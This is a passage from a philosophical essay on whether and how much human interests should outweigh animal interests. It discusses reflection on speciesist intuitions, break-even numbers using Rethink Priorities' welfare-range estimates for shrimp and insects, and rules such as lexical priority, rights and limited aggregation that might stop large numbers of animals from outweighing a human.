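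Jaquet replies that Keegan did hold the belief and would be changing his mind. He also predicts that most speciesists would insist that Anomaly and Irene are both human, even if they couldn't define "human". Similarly, a man can believe that free will matters while rejecting every definition of it he is offered.

Ideal reflection concerns what people would believe after considering such cases, so it makes little difference whether Keegan held the belief before he thought about oysters. Jaquet's prediction of what people would believe seems more plausible than Timmerman's. But Anomaly has no human genome and Irene has lost her human appearance, so the most obvious thing they still share with other humans is that they had human parents. Some people would accept that having human parents gives someone a higher status, as Scanlon did when he appealed to being "of human born". Others might find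 the idea less convincing once they had stated it plainly.

Shelly Kagan inferred from people's concern for Superman that most people are modal personists, not speciesists. Jaquet answers that a white woman who looks down on Black people is a racist even if she respects Asians, so people could be speciesists about pigs without being speciesists about Superman. He adds that most participants in the Atlan studies favoured humans over intelligent aliens. His figures average over choices between individuals with equal and unequal minds, but the results for equally advanced minds are similar, with 56 per cent favouring the human and 43 per cent choosing to flip a coin. These results count against Kagan's claim that hardly anyone would favour the human, though they also show that many people treat an intelligent alien as an equal.

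People often justify favouring humans by saying that humans are more intelligent. Stijn Bruers suggests that they use species as a convenient sign of mental ability, much as airlines use a pilot's age as a sign of failing eyesight. Jaquet imagines glasses that show a bright aura around anyone who is rational and self-aware. If Bruers were right, people would buy the glasses and start treating humans without an aura as badly as they treat animals. Jaquet thinks it much more likely that they would keep treating these humans well, and that they mention intelligence only because it sounds like a good reason. The chimpanzee studies support him, because most participants still favoured the human when they knew the chimpanzee was more capable.

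### Learning more about animal minds

Reflection would affect each defence differently because each depends on different beliefs. The claim that humans have larger interests depends on facts about what humans and animals can experience and lose. A doctor who treats a hiker before a deer for this reason would probably still accept it after learning everything about deer. Hopster suggests that culture transforms human lives so much that many human interests differ in kind from those of other animals. Someone who dies halfway through writing a novel, for example, loses something that no deer could have. But this difference would not give a woman's burn priority over a dog's equally bad one.

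An animal's place in Kagan's hierarchy also depends on facts about its mind. Shrimp would rise if scientists found that they make plans, and would have no moral standing if scientists found that they feel nothing and want nothing. Neither discovery would refute the hierarchy itself. It would be undermined by the conclusion that greater capacities matter only because they give a being more to gain or lose, but no fact about shrimp could settle whether that is true.

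### Applying a principle consistently

Consistency is a harder test for Cohen's argument than new facts would be. Someone who accepted the argument because it protected Daniel, the severely impaired man in the laboratory, would probably be unwilling to deny rights to Clara, the chimpanzee with an adult human's mind, as the argument requires.

She could protect both by saying that being human is enough for full status but isn't necessary. But then she couldn't justify Daniel's status by pointing to what other humans can do, unless she explained why an individual's kind can raise its status but never lower it. Otherwise, she would be treating being human as a basic reason. Her view might still be consistent, but she would have lost her argument for it.

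Modal personism has no difficulty with Clara, but it raises Daniel's status only if he could have been a person, which genetics or the philosophy of identity might rule out. Kagan is willing to give a girl who could never have been a person the same status as an animal with a similar mind, but Jaquet reports that nobody he has asked agrees. His survey was informal, but people who want a principle that protects every human would have to reject modal personism once they understood what it implies about the girl.

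### Looking for the tie between humans

The appeal to partiality depends on a real tie between humans. Someone might favour a stranger because "we're all in this together", then learn that the stranger lives in isolation, takes part in none of her institutions and has less to do with her than her dog does. If she had in mind mutual dependence or a shared way of life, she was mistaken about the tie. She might still have good reasons to favour the people who do share these things with her, but those reasons wouldn't cover all humans.

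She would also have to accept that if she may favour humans because they are hers, an Atlan may favour Atlans for the same reason. Many participants accepted this: 40 per cent said that the Atlan should save its fellow Atlan before a human, and only 14 per cent said it should save the human. Anyone who wants every alien visitor to put humans first would need another defence.

### An attachment with no factual claim

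Williams's defence is the hardest to correct because it does not depend on claims about human abilities, lost possibilities or relationships. A woman who cares about humans simply because they are human could learn everything about shrimp, acknowledge that Clara is a person, and still save the human stranger without contradicting herself. She would be inconsistent only if she also claimed that belonging to a group can never be a basic reason to favour someone, perhaps to explain what is wrong with racism.

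Surviving correction in this way doesn't show that her attachment is justified. Suppose a landlord dislikes people with a certain accent and doesn't want them in his building, though he doesn't think they are dishonest or pay late. Learning more about them might not change his dislike, because it never depended on a belief about them, but he would still be treating them unfairly. A critic of human priority can say the same about the woman. She can reply that her concern for humans is more like love for a child than dislike of an accent. But both attitudes can survive correction, so she needs a further argument to show which one hers resembles.

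Ideal reflection must also correct for bias, and this may threaten her attachment more than new facts would. Richard Brandt expected reflection to weaken some of the desires people absorb from their culture, and if Wilks and her colleagues are right, the strong preference for humans may be one of them. Caviola and colleagues speculate that this preference extends a tendency to favour one's own group, which may have evolved because it encouraged cooperation. If so, people would have the preference whether or not it was justified, but the same could be true of parents' love for their children.

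Suppose the woman's attachment survives all this and her neighbour, who has reflected equally well, cares as much about shrimp as about people. On Brandt's view, both attitudes could be rational, but on Michael Smith's view, the disagreement would suggest that at least one of them still had something to learn.

### Disagreement and psychological evidence

Philosophers who have thought about animals for decades also disagree. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Director thinks that both sides of this debate include "epistemic peers", people who are roughly equal in intelligence, freedom from bias, knowledge of the evidence and sincerity. If they recognise each other as peers, critics of speciesism can't rationally dismiss the speciesists as prejudiced, since that would mean calling them irrational, careless with evidence and badly motivated.

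This defends speciesists against an accusation, but it doesn't establish how confident they should be. If two friends add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals, both should be less sure until they have checked. By the same reasoning, philosophers who find it obvious that human pain counts for more should be less certain when a peer disagrees, as should those who find equal consideration obvious. The disagreement therefore doesn't favour either intuition.

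A critic could deny that the two sides are peers, as Director anticipates. Every human benefits from putting humans first, so an intuition in favour of doing so may be less trustworthy than one against it. Singer, by contrast, argues against his own interest as a human. Director also lists many philosophers whose views support speciesism, but they don't all give the same reasons. Williams, Cohen and Kagan each give a different one, and Kagan would rank Clara above Daniel while Cohen would give rights only to Daniel. Their shared conclusion therefore gives little support to any one of these reasons.

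Hopster says that psychology could help show whether to trust an intuition by explaining how people form it, though proving that most people are speciesists would not prove speciesism right. If disgust makes a practice seem wrong, for instance, that is a poor reason to believe it is wrong, because disgust responds to things that have nothing to do with morality. Jaquet has argued that people come to believe in human priority partly to ease their discomfort about eating animals. Hopster finds this approach promising but says its success depends on how much of the belief meat-eating explains, which nobody had established when he wrote.

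Hopster also imagines researchers finding that speciesist intuitions are quick and superficial, while opposition to speciesism emerges only after long reflection. He thinks this would cast doubt on the speciesist intuitions. In earlier research that Caviola describes in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, people with more speciesist attitudes tended to score lower on a measure of open-minded thinking, but education made no difference. This is some evidence that reflection weakens the attitude, but something else, such as upbringing, might make people both less open-minded and more speciesist.

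These studies all measure people's present attitudes, mostly through choices in imaginary emergencies, rather than the attitudes they would hold after ideal reflection. Researchers could come closer by giving people a year to study animal minds and discuss the best arguments on both sides. If half the participants still put humans first at the end, that would show that the attitude can withstand a good deal of information and argument. It would not show whether those participants had recognised a real reason or kept an old preference.

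## Finite discounts and the numbers that overcome them

Someone who still puts humans first after careful reflection has to decide how much extra weight to give them. If that weight is finite and she adds up interests across animals, the interests of enough shrimp will outweigh those of a hospital patient, and we can calculate how many shrimp from her weights.

### The break-even number

A human's interest can count for more than an animal's because the human has more at stake, because humans have a higher moral status, or because the person deciding is partial to humans. Suppose these factors multiply. Let *h* be the size of the human's interest and *a* the size of the animal's. Let *s* be the extra weight for the human's status and *p* the extra weight for partiality. Then *n* animals outweigh one human when

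*n* × *a* > *h* × *s* × *p*

The break-even number is therefore *h* × *s* × *p* ÷ *a*. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's pain is 100 times as bad for him as a shrimp's painful death is for the shrimp, his status multiplies this by 10, and a nurse's partiality multiplies it by 5. The break-even number is then 5,000, so for the nurse the deaths of 5,001 shrimp outweigh his pain. A Martian who accepts the same hierarchy but has no ties to humans would favour the shrimp at 1,001, and a unitarian Martian would at 101.

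If we raise the weight for status to a billion, the break-even number becomes 500 billion, which is still finite. It is also finite if partiality adds a fixed bonus instead of multiplying, because the human's side is still a finite amount and each further shrimp adds the same amount to the other side. To avoid having a break-even number, the nurse would have to make each further shrimp count for less, refuse to add up such small claims, or give humans lexical priority, which no amount of a lower-ranked good can overcome.

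Doubt about whether animals are sentient has the same limited effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance that shrimp feel anything, and we discount the weight of their interests in proportion, the nurse's break-even number rises from 5,000 to 50,000. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an extreme case that Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging", in which microbes have a tiny chance of being sentient but are so numerous that they might still take priority.

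### Counting one difference twice

One can easily count the same difference between humans and animals twice in this formula. The research organisation Rethink Priorities warns in *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* that people who seem to be discussing moral status are often discussing how much welfare an animal is capable of. Confusing the two can make an animal's experience seem more or less important than it is.

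Suppose a woman says she would rather spare one stranger a painful injury than spare 10,000 shrimp a painful death. Her answer probably already reflects the likelihood that shrimp feel less than people, the chance that they feel nothing, and her own sympathy for humans. If an economist treats the 10,000 as a weight for moral status alone, then multiplies it by 100 because shrimp feel less, he gets a million but has counted their lesser capacity to feel twice.

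Asking her about equally bad burns would avoid this mistake, because any extra weight for the human's burn would then have to come from status or partiality.

Believers in hierarchy such as Kagan deliberately count the same capacity twice, so doing so isn't always a mistake. Rethink Priorities suggests comparing their views with unitarianism using "status-adjusted welfare", which is an individual's welfare multiplied by the weight for that individual's status.

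### Ten quintillion insects

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures show how much more human interests might have to count to outweigh those of insects. If there are 10¹⁹ insects and each has a millionth of an average human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of 10¹³ humans. That is about 1,250 times the total for a human population of 8 billion. If the chance that insects are sentient is only 10 per cent, multiplying by that chance gives an expected total that is still about 125 times humanity's.

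If each human counted for 1,000 times as much as the size of their interests alone would suggest, the insects' total interests would still slightly outweigh humanity's. A weight of 2,000 would favour humanity, and any weight above 125 would be enough if we include the 10 per cent chance that insects are sentient. But if each insect has a billionth of a human's capacity instead of a millionth, a weight of 2 is enough even if insects are certainly sentient. The result can therefore depend as much on a guess about insect minds as on the moral theory.

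The same figures apply to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's trolley case, in which a trolley will kill either ten million ants or one's neighbour. If each ant has a millionth as much at stake as the neighbour, the ants' interests equal those of ten people, so we would save the neighbour if we gave the neighbour's interests any weight above 10. If the ants have only a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, the two sides are equal before we give the neighbour any extra weight.

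Kagan gives no ratios for his six illustrative levels of status, so we have to supply them. Insects are five levels below persons. If status halves at each level, a person has 32 times the status of an insect, and the insects' total is still about 39 times humanity's. If each level counts for a quarter of the one above, the insects' total is still slightly larger. If it counts for a fifth, a person has 3,125 times an insect's status, and humanity's total is 2.5 times the insects'.

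A hierarchy this steep would also greatly reduce the weight of larger animals' pain. With a ratio of a fifth, a pig's pain would count a twenty-fifth as much as an equal human pain, and a hen's less than a six-hundredth as much. Kagan, who thinks people underrate animals, would probably find these weights too low. He could instead put a large drop just above the insects and smaller ones higher up, but he would have to explain why status falls so sharply there. He couldn't just say that insects feel less, because the figure of a millionth already accounts for that.

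### How much an animal can feel

Whether a millionth is a reasonable figure is partly a scientific question. In 2023, Rethink Priorities published estimates of the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species, from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its best and worst experiences can be. They also assumed unitarianism, so their figures include no extra weight for human status.

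Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 90 traits that might indicate more intense feelings, and used several models to turn the results into estimates. They then adjusted these estimates for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans, and for the chance that each species is sentient.

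The table gives some of the results, with the human welfare range set at 1. The last column gives the break-even number based on the median, assuming that the human's pain and each animal's pain take up the same share of their respective welfare ranges and that the human gets no extra weight.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 2 |
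| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 3 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 11 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 14 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 32 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 77 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 500 |

These figures compare experiences at a given time and leave out how long animals live, so they don't mean that a human life is worth three chickens. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal that has half a human's welfare range and lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80. Over a lifetime, the human has 16 times the animal's capacity for welfare.

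The estimates for insects are far above a millionth. If the typical insect had the silkworm's median of 0.002, the total for the world's ten quintillion insects would be about 2.5 million times humanity's, and it would still be larger than humanity's if status fell tenfold at each of Kagan's levels. But many insects are much smaller than silkworms, so silkworms may be a poor guide to the rest, and Rethink Priorities does not claim that the silkworm figure applies to insects in general.

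The estimates are so uncertain that the range for shrimp runs from zero to slightly more than a human. A median also gives little idea of how much the high values could matter. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which reports a version of the estimates that includes neuron counts, gives shrimp a median of 0.029 but a mean of 0.19. The mean is the right figure for adding up expected suffering, and using it lowers the break-even number from about 34 shrimp to about 5.

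Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many traits are unknown in many species and that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait. This could make animals look more similar to humans than they are, although Rethink Priorities tried to prevent this by counting missing data against animals. The results also include oddities, such as bees ranking above salmon. The researchers found this ranking implausible but kept it because they had no principled way to correct it.

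The philosopher Heather Browning discusses a deeper problem in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*. If two animals score differently on a measure of welfare, they may feel differently, or the same feeling may produce different scores in different animals. We can't tell which from the data. A shrimp that tends an injured antenna as persistently as a man nurses a burned hand might be in as much pain as he is, or in hardly any.

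Rethink Priorities calls its estimates the best available, but only placeholders. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, agrees that the project is the most comprehensive attempt to compare species, but thinks many people in the effective altruism movement are too confident in its results. The project later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), whose website describes the results as tentative and "proof-of-concept". The book's estimate for shrimp is considerably higher than the earlier one. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, expects the estimates to keep changing, but stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain.

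I think the evidence is too weak to support any particular break-even number for shrimp, but it does make it harder to assume that their interests are negligible. Rejecting hedonism would not necessarily change the result much. Rethink Priorities argues that pleasure and pain also matter a great deal on most other theories of welfare, so rejecting hedonism might reduce the animal estimates by only about two-thirds. That would raise the median break-even number for shrimp from about 32 to about 97.

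### What an effort achieves

A donor has to compare what her money would do for humans with what it would do for insects. So even if insects' interests add up to 1,250 times as much as humanity's, it doesn't follow that people should spend 1,250 times as much on them. If a donor has no way to help insects, their total interests give her no reason to send money to an insect charity.

The number of animals an action would affect can be a misleading guide to how much harm it would prevent. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why a policy of avoiding harm to sentient creatures wouldn't require us to raze London, since so many insects and other animals die there every year. One answer is that razing the city probably wouldn't prevent those deaths, because insects would live and die in the meadows that replaced it, perhaps in greater numbers.

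Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) compares two uses of the same resources: keeping one human alive and producing yayflies. Yayflies, from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, are gnats engineered to spend a few hours in intense joy before they die. Schwitzgebel supposes we could produce a hundred million of them a day for the cost of keeping one human alive. He gives them a one in a thousand chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime each. Over a human life, which he rounds up to 100,000 days, the flies' expected pleasure equals that of 10,000 human lifetimes. Schwitzgebel gives the total as a thousand, but his figures multiply to 10,000. A human would therefore need a weight above 10,000 to take priority. But this depends on our being able to make happy insects cheaply, which nobody knows how to do.

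The donor choosing between hip replacements and less painful slaughter for shrimp can make the same comparison. The figures here are invented. Suppose £10,000 pays for either one operation, which spares a patient the equivalent of 1,000 days of severe pain, or a less painful death for a million shrimp. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that shrimp are sentient and that, if they are, each avoids pain equivalent to a hundredth of a day of severe human pain. The shrimp's expected benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 2,000 days. This is twice the patient's benefit, so any human weight above 2 favours the patient.

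If the campaign reaches 100,000 shrimp, the benefit falls to 200 days and the patient comes first without any extra weight. If it reaches 100 million, the patient needs a weight above 200 to come first. The calculation doesn't use the total number of shrimp in the world.

Large populations still matter indirectly, because they allow people to help many animals at once. Rethink Priorities forecasts that people could slaughter almost 6 trillion farmed animals in 2033, about 95 per cent of them invertebrates. In an industry of that size, a new stunning machine or a change in the law might affect billions of animals for a modest sum. The donor's decision would then depend on how much the change helped each animal and how likely it was to work.

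An animal's welfare range also differs from the size of its interest in a particular change. Rethink Priorities supposes, for example, that hens have a tenth of a human's welfare range, and that in conventional cages they are half as badly off as they could be, but in a cage-free system only a quarter as badly off. Moving one hen to the cage-free system for a year would then do as much good as 0.025 of a year of healthy human life, so moving 40 hens would do as much good as one full year. If a human had 100 times a hen's moral status, the break-even number would rise to 4,000 hens.

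### Partiality and the comparison with parents

Partiality permits someone to favour humans but doesn't require it, so a weight for partiality limits how much she may favour them. Suppose the donor's tie to other humans permits her to give their interests up to 10 times their ordinary weight, and she believes that all animals have the same status. She may choose either the operation or the campaign if the campaign achieves twice as much, but if it achieves 200 times as much, she has to help the shrimp, unless morality also lets her spend her money as she likes.

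Some defenders of partiality might deny that numbers can ever outweigh it, but the comparison with parents seems to count against them. A mother may save her own daughter from drowning before two other children, and perhaps before twenty. But most people would probably say she should leave her daughter if she were the only person who could close the floodgates and save a city. If even a parent's priority for a child gives way at some number, the much weaker tie between human strangers should give way sooner.

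Whether a parent's priority really gives way is open to dispute. We would probably forgive a mother who let the city drown, because hardly anyone could leave her child to die, but we can forgive her without thinking she did the right thing. Parents also buy piano lessons with money that could treat sick children abroad, and few people tell them to stop. That money would help only a few of the millions of children who are sick, so our acceptance of the lessons doesn't show that numbers make no difference to partiality.

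Another weakness of the comparison is that the children in the city are human too. The number at which the mother gives way measures how much more her daughter counts for her than other children do, but not how much more humans count for her than animals do. She might give her daughter 1,000 times the weight of another child and give any child a billion times the weight of a dog. We therefore need separate evidence that the tie between human strangers is weak.

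What people think they owe each other is some evidence of this. A mother might give her daughter a kidney and spend years nursing her, but few people think they should do the same for a stranger just because the stranger is human. If the tie between strangers requires so little of us when only our own comfort is at stake, it is hard to believe that it could outweigh the suffering of however many animals.

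Even then, it can take more animals to outweigh a weaker tie than it takes children to outweigh a stronger one. Suppose the mother gives her daughter 1,000 times the weight of another child, and a human stranger 10 times the weight of an animal with equal interests. It then takes 1,001 other children to outweigh her daughter. If a shrimp has a ten-thousandth as much at stake as the stranger, it takes 100,001 shrimp to outweigh him. Her tie to the stranger is 100 times weaker, but the number needed is about 100 times larger because each shrimp has so little at stake. If the animals were dogs with burns as painful as the stranger's, 11 would be enough.

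A defender could reply that a thousand children have a claim on the mother that a billion mosquitoes don't. Hardly anyone would expect her to let her daughter die to save the mosquitoes. That reaction may be right, but her love for her daughter can't be the only reason for it, since the thousand children outweigh that same love. If she should save her daughter however many mosquitoes there are, it must be because mosquitoes feel nothing or because their interests, however many are added together, can't outweigh a child's life.

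## Rules that could stop numbers from deciding

Suppose a mother would save her daughter over any number of mosquitoes, even if mosquitoes feel pain. To justify this, she needs a block, a rule under which the mosquitoes' interests never add up to enough to outweigh her daughter's, and not just a large weight on her daughter's interests. Philosophers have developed several rules that could serve as blocks, mostly by thinking about conflicts between humans. Some of these rules protect humans against large numbers of animals less than one might expect, and others protect animals too.

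### Lexical priority

The simplest such rule is lexical priority. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Someone who gave human interests lexical priority would consider animals only when the human interests on both sides were exactly equal. If the rule covered all human interests, a diner's enjoyment of one lobster would outweigh the suffering of every lobster in the sea. A more sensible version would cover only vital human interests, such as staying alive.

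Even this would leave animals with almost nothing. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, points out that donors can almost always save human lives by giving to effective charities. If a human life outweighed any benefit to small animals, donors should never spend money on those animals, however cheaply they could help. Lohmar thinks the same applies to small amounts of time. A woman who stops to free a bee from her kitchen uses a minute that, added to many others, could have helped a person. A defender could reply that people may spend some of their time as they like, so she may free the bee just as she may do a crossword, but on this view it would still be better to save the minute for helping people.

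None of the main defences of human priority implies lexical priority, though a defender might derive it from a theory of welfare. Some philosophers believe that certain goods, such as scientific understanding, add more to a life than any amount of simple pleasure. If only humans can have these goods, no quantity of shrimp pleasure would match a good human life. But this view would not give a woman's burn priority over the burns of a thousand dogs, because relief from a burn isn't one of the higher goods. The view would also imply that she should give up every simple pleasure for slightly more understanding. Lohmar asks whether people who hold such a theory would give absolute priority to beings whose goods were superior to ours in the same way.

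### A ceiling on the total

Another rule lets animals' interests add up, but only to a limit. Suppose the first shrimp that a campaign spares counts for one unit, and each further shrimp counts for 99.9999 per cent as much as the one before. The total never reaches a million units, because 1 + *r* + *r*² + … approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), and here *r* is 0.999999. If saving a human life is worth two million units, sparing shrimp can never outweigh it, however many are spared.

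A limit of this kind makes later shrimp count for less, even though they suffer just as much as the earlier ones. In this example, the first ten million shrimp bring the total to about 999,955 units, and the next trillion add only about 45. Derek Parfit considered such limits for human populations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and thought that extra suffering is always just as bad, however many others suffer.

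It is also unclear which animals the ceiling should cover. If it covers all the shrimp in the world, their suffering is so close to the ceiling that sparing a million of them would count for almost nothing, even compared with a stubbed toe. If it covers only the shrimp that one decision affects, ten campaigns that each spare ten million shrimp would together count for almost ten times as much as one that spares a hundred million. A separate ceiling for each species would let a million insect species together outweigh a human life, while a single ceiling for all animals would make a chimpanzee's agony almost irrelevant because so many shrimp are suffering.

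No defence of human priority supports a ceiling on how much animal pain can count in total. If shrimp have a lower moral status, each shrimp's pain counts for less, but that is no reason for it to count for even less as the number of shrimp grows.

### Rights against being sacrificed

Carl Cohen held that nobody may experiment on an unwilling man, however many animals the results would save. Many philosophers who believe in rights think that rights give way when enough is at stake. Suppose we may kill an innocent person only if this saves more than a thousand people. If each shrimp's life counts for a millionth of a person's, we may also kill him to save more than a billion shrimp. A right like this only raises the break-even number, unless animal interests can never count towards the threshold.

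Animals may have rights too. In his lectures *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Kagan explored a hierarchy in which animals have weaker rights than people, and some animals have weaker rights than others. The weaker an animal's rights, the less good it would take to justify harming it. People would then have stronger protection than pigs, and pigs stronger protection than fish, but no one's protection would be absolute.

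Even an absolute right limits only what we may do to people. If a runaway trolley is heading for ten million ants, someone who turns it towards her neighbour kills him, and his rights may forbid this. If it is already heading for the neighbour, someone who leaves it alone fails to save him, which a right not to be killed doesn't forbid. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin makes a similar point about humans in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017). Someone could believe we should prevent a huge number of headaches rather than save one life, but that we may not kill anyone to prevent them.

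Rights against being sacrificed therefore don't settle whether a donor should fund hip replacements or help shrimp. A right to aid could settle some similar choices. If citizens have a right to health care from their government, officials may not spend the hospital's budget on shrimp. But citizens hold this right against their own government, not against private donors, and the government's budget limits what they can claim.

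### Scheffler's prerogative

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial calculation would. Suppose a woman may give her own interests 100 times their impartial weight, and a holiday is worth 10 units to her. She may take the holiday unless giving it up would do more than 1,000 units of good for others. If sparing each shrimp does a thousandth of a unit of good, she must give up the holiday when doing so would spare more than a million shrimp.

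The multiplier has to be finite, since an infinite one would let her put even a trivial interest of her own ahead of the lives of everyone in a city. The prerogative therefore lets her give her own interests extra weight, but large enough numbers can still outweigh them. It also applies mainly to her own sacrifices, so it may explain why she needn't sell her house to help insects, but it doesn't explain why strangers in a hospital should come before shrimp.

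### Refusing to add across beings

Every calculation so far assumes that one being's good can be added to another's. Bernard Williams, who denied that there is any universal point of view from which to judge the world, was suspicious of such totals. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has a theory of what is wrong with them. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she writes that goodness and importance are "tethered", meaning that everything good is good for someone and everything important is important to someone. Food is good for a shrimp because it helps the shrimp stay alive and function well, but the combined good of a trillion shrimp is not good for anyone.

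In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, Korsgaard accepts that helping both Jack and Jill seems better than helping only Jack, which makes it look as if goods add up. She thinks the problem with adding them up appears only when someone has to lose for the total to rise. If we take something from Jill because Jack would enjoy it more, things are better for Jack and worse for Jill, and in her view there is no further sense in which they are better overall. She concludes in *Animal Selves and the Good* that we may appeal to the good only for changes that make nobody worse off. Her later *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) argues that aggregation makes no sense.

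This would stop a trillion shrimp from outweighing a hospital patient, but it doesn't defend human priority, because Korsgaard also denies that we can rank creatures by importance. The patient therefore doesn't outweigh the shrimp either. According to Sebo's *Review of Fellow Creatures* (2019), she thinks that people who value themselves as ends must also value other humans and animals as ends. On her view, humans help make the moral law, and animals receive rights under it. The donor would have to choose on some other basis, such as fairness, her promises or her ties to the patients.

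She could also compare individuals one at a time and help whoever has the most to lose. Tom Regan did this in a 1985 exchange with Singer in The New York Review of Books. He imagined four humans and a dog in a lifeboat that could hold only four. Regan thought the humans would be justified in throwing the dog overboard because death would harm it less than any of them. The same would be true of a million dogs, since no dog would lose as much as any of the humans. But he added that if death harmed a dog more than it harmed each of a million humans, it would not be wrong to throw the humans overboard.

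Regan condemned animal experiments because they force animals to face dangers they would otherwise avoid, whereas everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger. Singer replied by imagining a virus that threatens both dogs and humans, and that scientists can cure only by performing fatal experiments on some of those already infected. By Regan's reasoning, the scientists could experiment on a million dogs rather than one human. Singer pointed out that this would permit more animal experiments than utilitarianism does, since a utilitarian would say that the dogs' losses outweighed the human's once enough dogs were involved.

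If individuals must be compared one at a time, and each human has larger interests than any animal, then no number of animals can outweigh one human. But the same method would also favour saving one person from death over saving a billion people from paralysis, which Lohmar finds highly implausible. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* objects that anyone who won't move from what is good for individuals to what is good overall is refusing to care about more than one person at once. Korsgaard could answer that a mother can love each of her five children without adding together what is good for each. But if the mother could rescue either one child or the other four, her love for each of the four would seem to give her a reason to save all four.

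### Limited aggregation

Many people think that we should save one person from death rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, but that preventing enough cases of paralysis would be more important. T. M. Scanlon suggested that harms add up against a more serious harm only if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, a view called limited aggregation.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a detailed version in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended it more fully in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). On his view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and we should satisfy the claims that count whose combined strength is greatest.

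Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough by imagining a person who must choose between her own claim and a stranger's, and who cares about herself as much as morality allows. A man about to become paraplegic may use his resources to prevent this rather than save a stranger's life, so his claim counts. A man with a headache may not put relieving it ahead of the stranger's life, so his claim doesn't count, even if a billion other people have the same claim. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and philosophers, 64 per cent gave the same pair of answers as Voorhoeve, and only 5 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh a life. He warns that the sample was unrepresentative.

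Under his test, a finite multiplier can stop weak claims from adding up to outweigh a much stronger one. If people may give their own interests up to 100 times the weight of a stranger's, a claim less than a hundredth as strong as the stranger's doesn't count against it, however many people have such a claim.

This rule doesn't stop the interests of most farm animals from being added up against ours. Eggel and Martin (2022), in *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks*, assume that animals have a lower moral status than humans, but argue that their interests in health and survival are similar enough to ours to count. They conclude that farmers should sometimes not cull infected animals, even if some people may die as a result. The rule could also protect animals from large numbers of humans. If giving up chicken would be a small loss for each diner and a hen suffers terribly, perhaps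 no number of diners could outweigh her suffering. One reply is that a person's interest in eating animal products, over a long human life, could be larger than a farm animal's interest in escaping its short and miserable one. The forum post *Partial aggregation's utility monster* considers this reply but finds it dubious.

Whether a shrimp's claim is relevant to a human's may depend on whether we compare momentary pains or whole lives. Rethink Priorities' median estimate puts a shrimp's welfare range at any given moment at 0.031 of a human's, which might be enough for its worst pain to count against a severe human pain. But if a farmed shrimp lives for six months and a human for 80 years, the shrimp's lifetime range is about a five-thousandth of the human's. A believer in hierarchy could also discount the shrimp's momentary pain. If a shrimp has a thousandth of a person's status, its worst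 pain counts for about 0.00003 of the worst human pain and is probably irrelevant. Hierarchy and limited aggregation together can therefore stop any number of shrimp pains from outweighing a severe human pain, even when neither would do so alone.

However, a shrimp might pass Voorhoeve's test. Shrimp have no duties to strangers, so morality doesn't limit how much a shrimp may favour itself. We could then sympathise with its claim when it competes with any human's. A defender of human priority would have to restrict the test to beings that owe one another concern, and explain why beings that owe nothing should lose their claims.

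Tomlin raises another problem for cases where each side includes people with claims of different strengths. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and the rule favours the ten. We then add ten people who face mild impairment to each side. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim on the other side, the people added to the dying person's side count, because mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but those added to the other side don't, because it isn't relevant to death. Adding equal claims to both sides could therefore change whom we should save. We could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side, but Tomlin argues that this also has unacceptable results.

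### Lohmar's high-welfare species

Lohmar asks whether limited aggregation can protect human lives from very numerous small animals. He calls a species low-welfare if its members' lifetime welfare range is at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. The largest benefit we could give any one member is then tiny compared with saving a human life. If no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a much larger benefit to someone else, as the headache case suggests, then helping any number of these animals cannot outweigh saving a human life.

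He objects by imagining a high-welfare species whose members live so long, or feel so intensely, that even the best human life is tiny in comparison. Suppose that saving one of them does a million times as much good as the greatest benefit a human could receive, and that the same resources could give a billion humans that greatest benefit. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. But each human benefit is tiny compared with the benefit to the high-welfare being, so the argument for putting humans ahead of large numbers of small animals now implies that we should save that being instead.

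Lohmar finds this clearly wrong. He allows that one such being might come before a million humans, and denies only that it comes before any number of them, however large. He adds that we have little reason to suspect bias in this judgment, because we know of no such species and so gain almost nothing from denying it absolute priority. But we gain a great deal from having absolute priority over insects.

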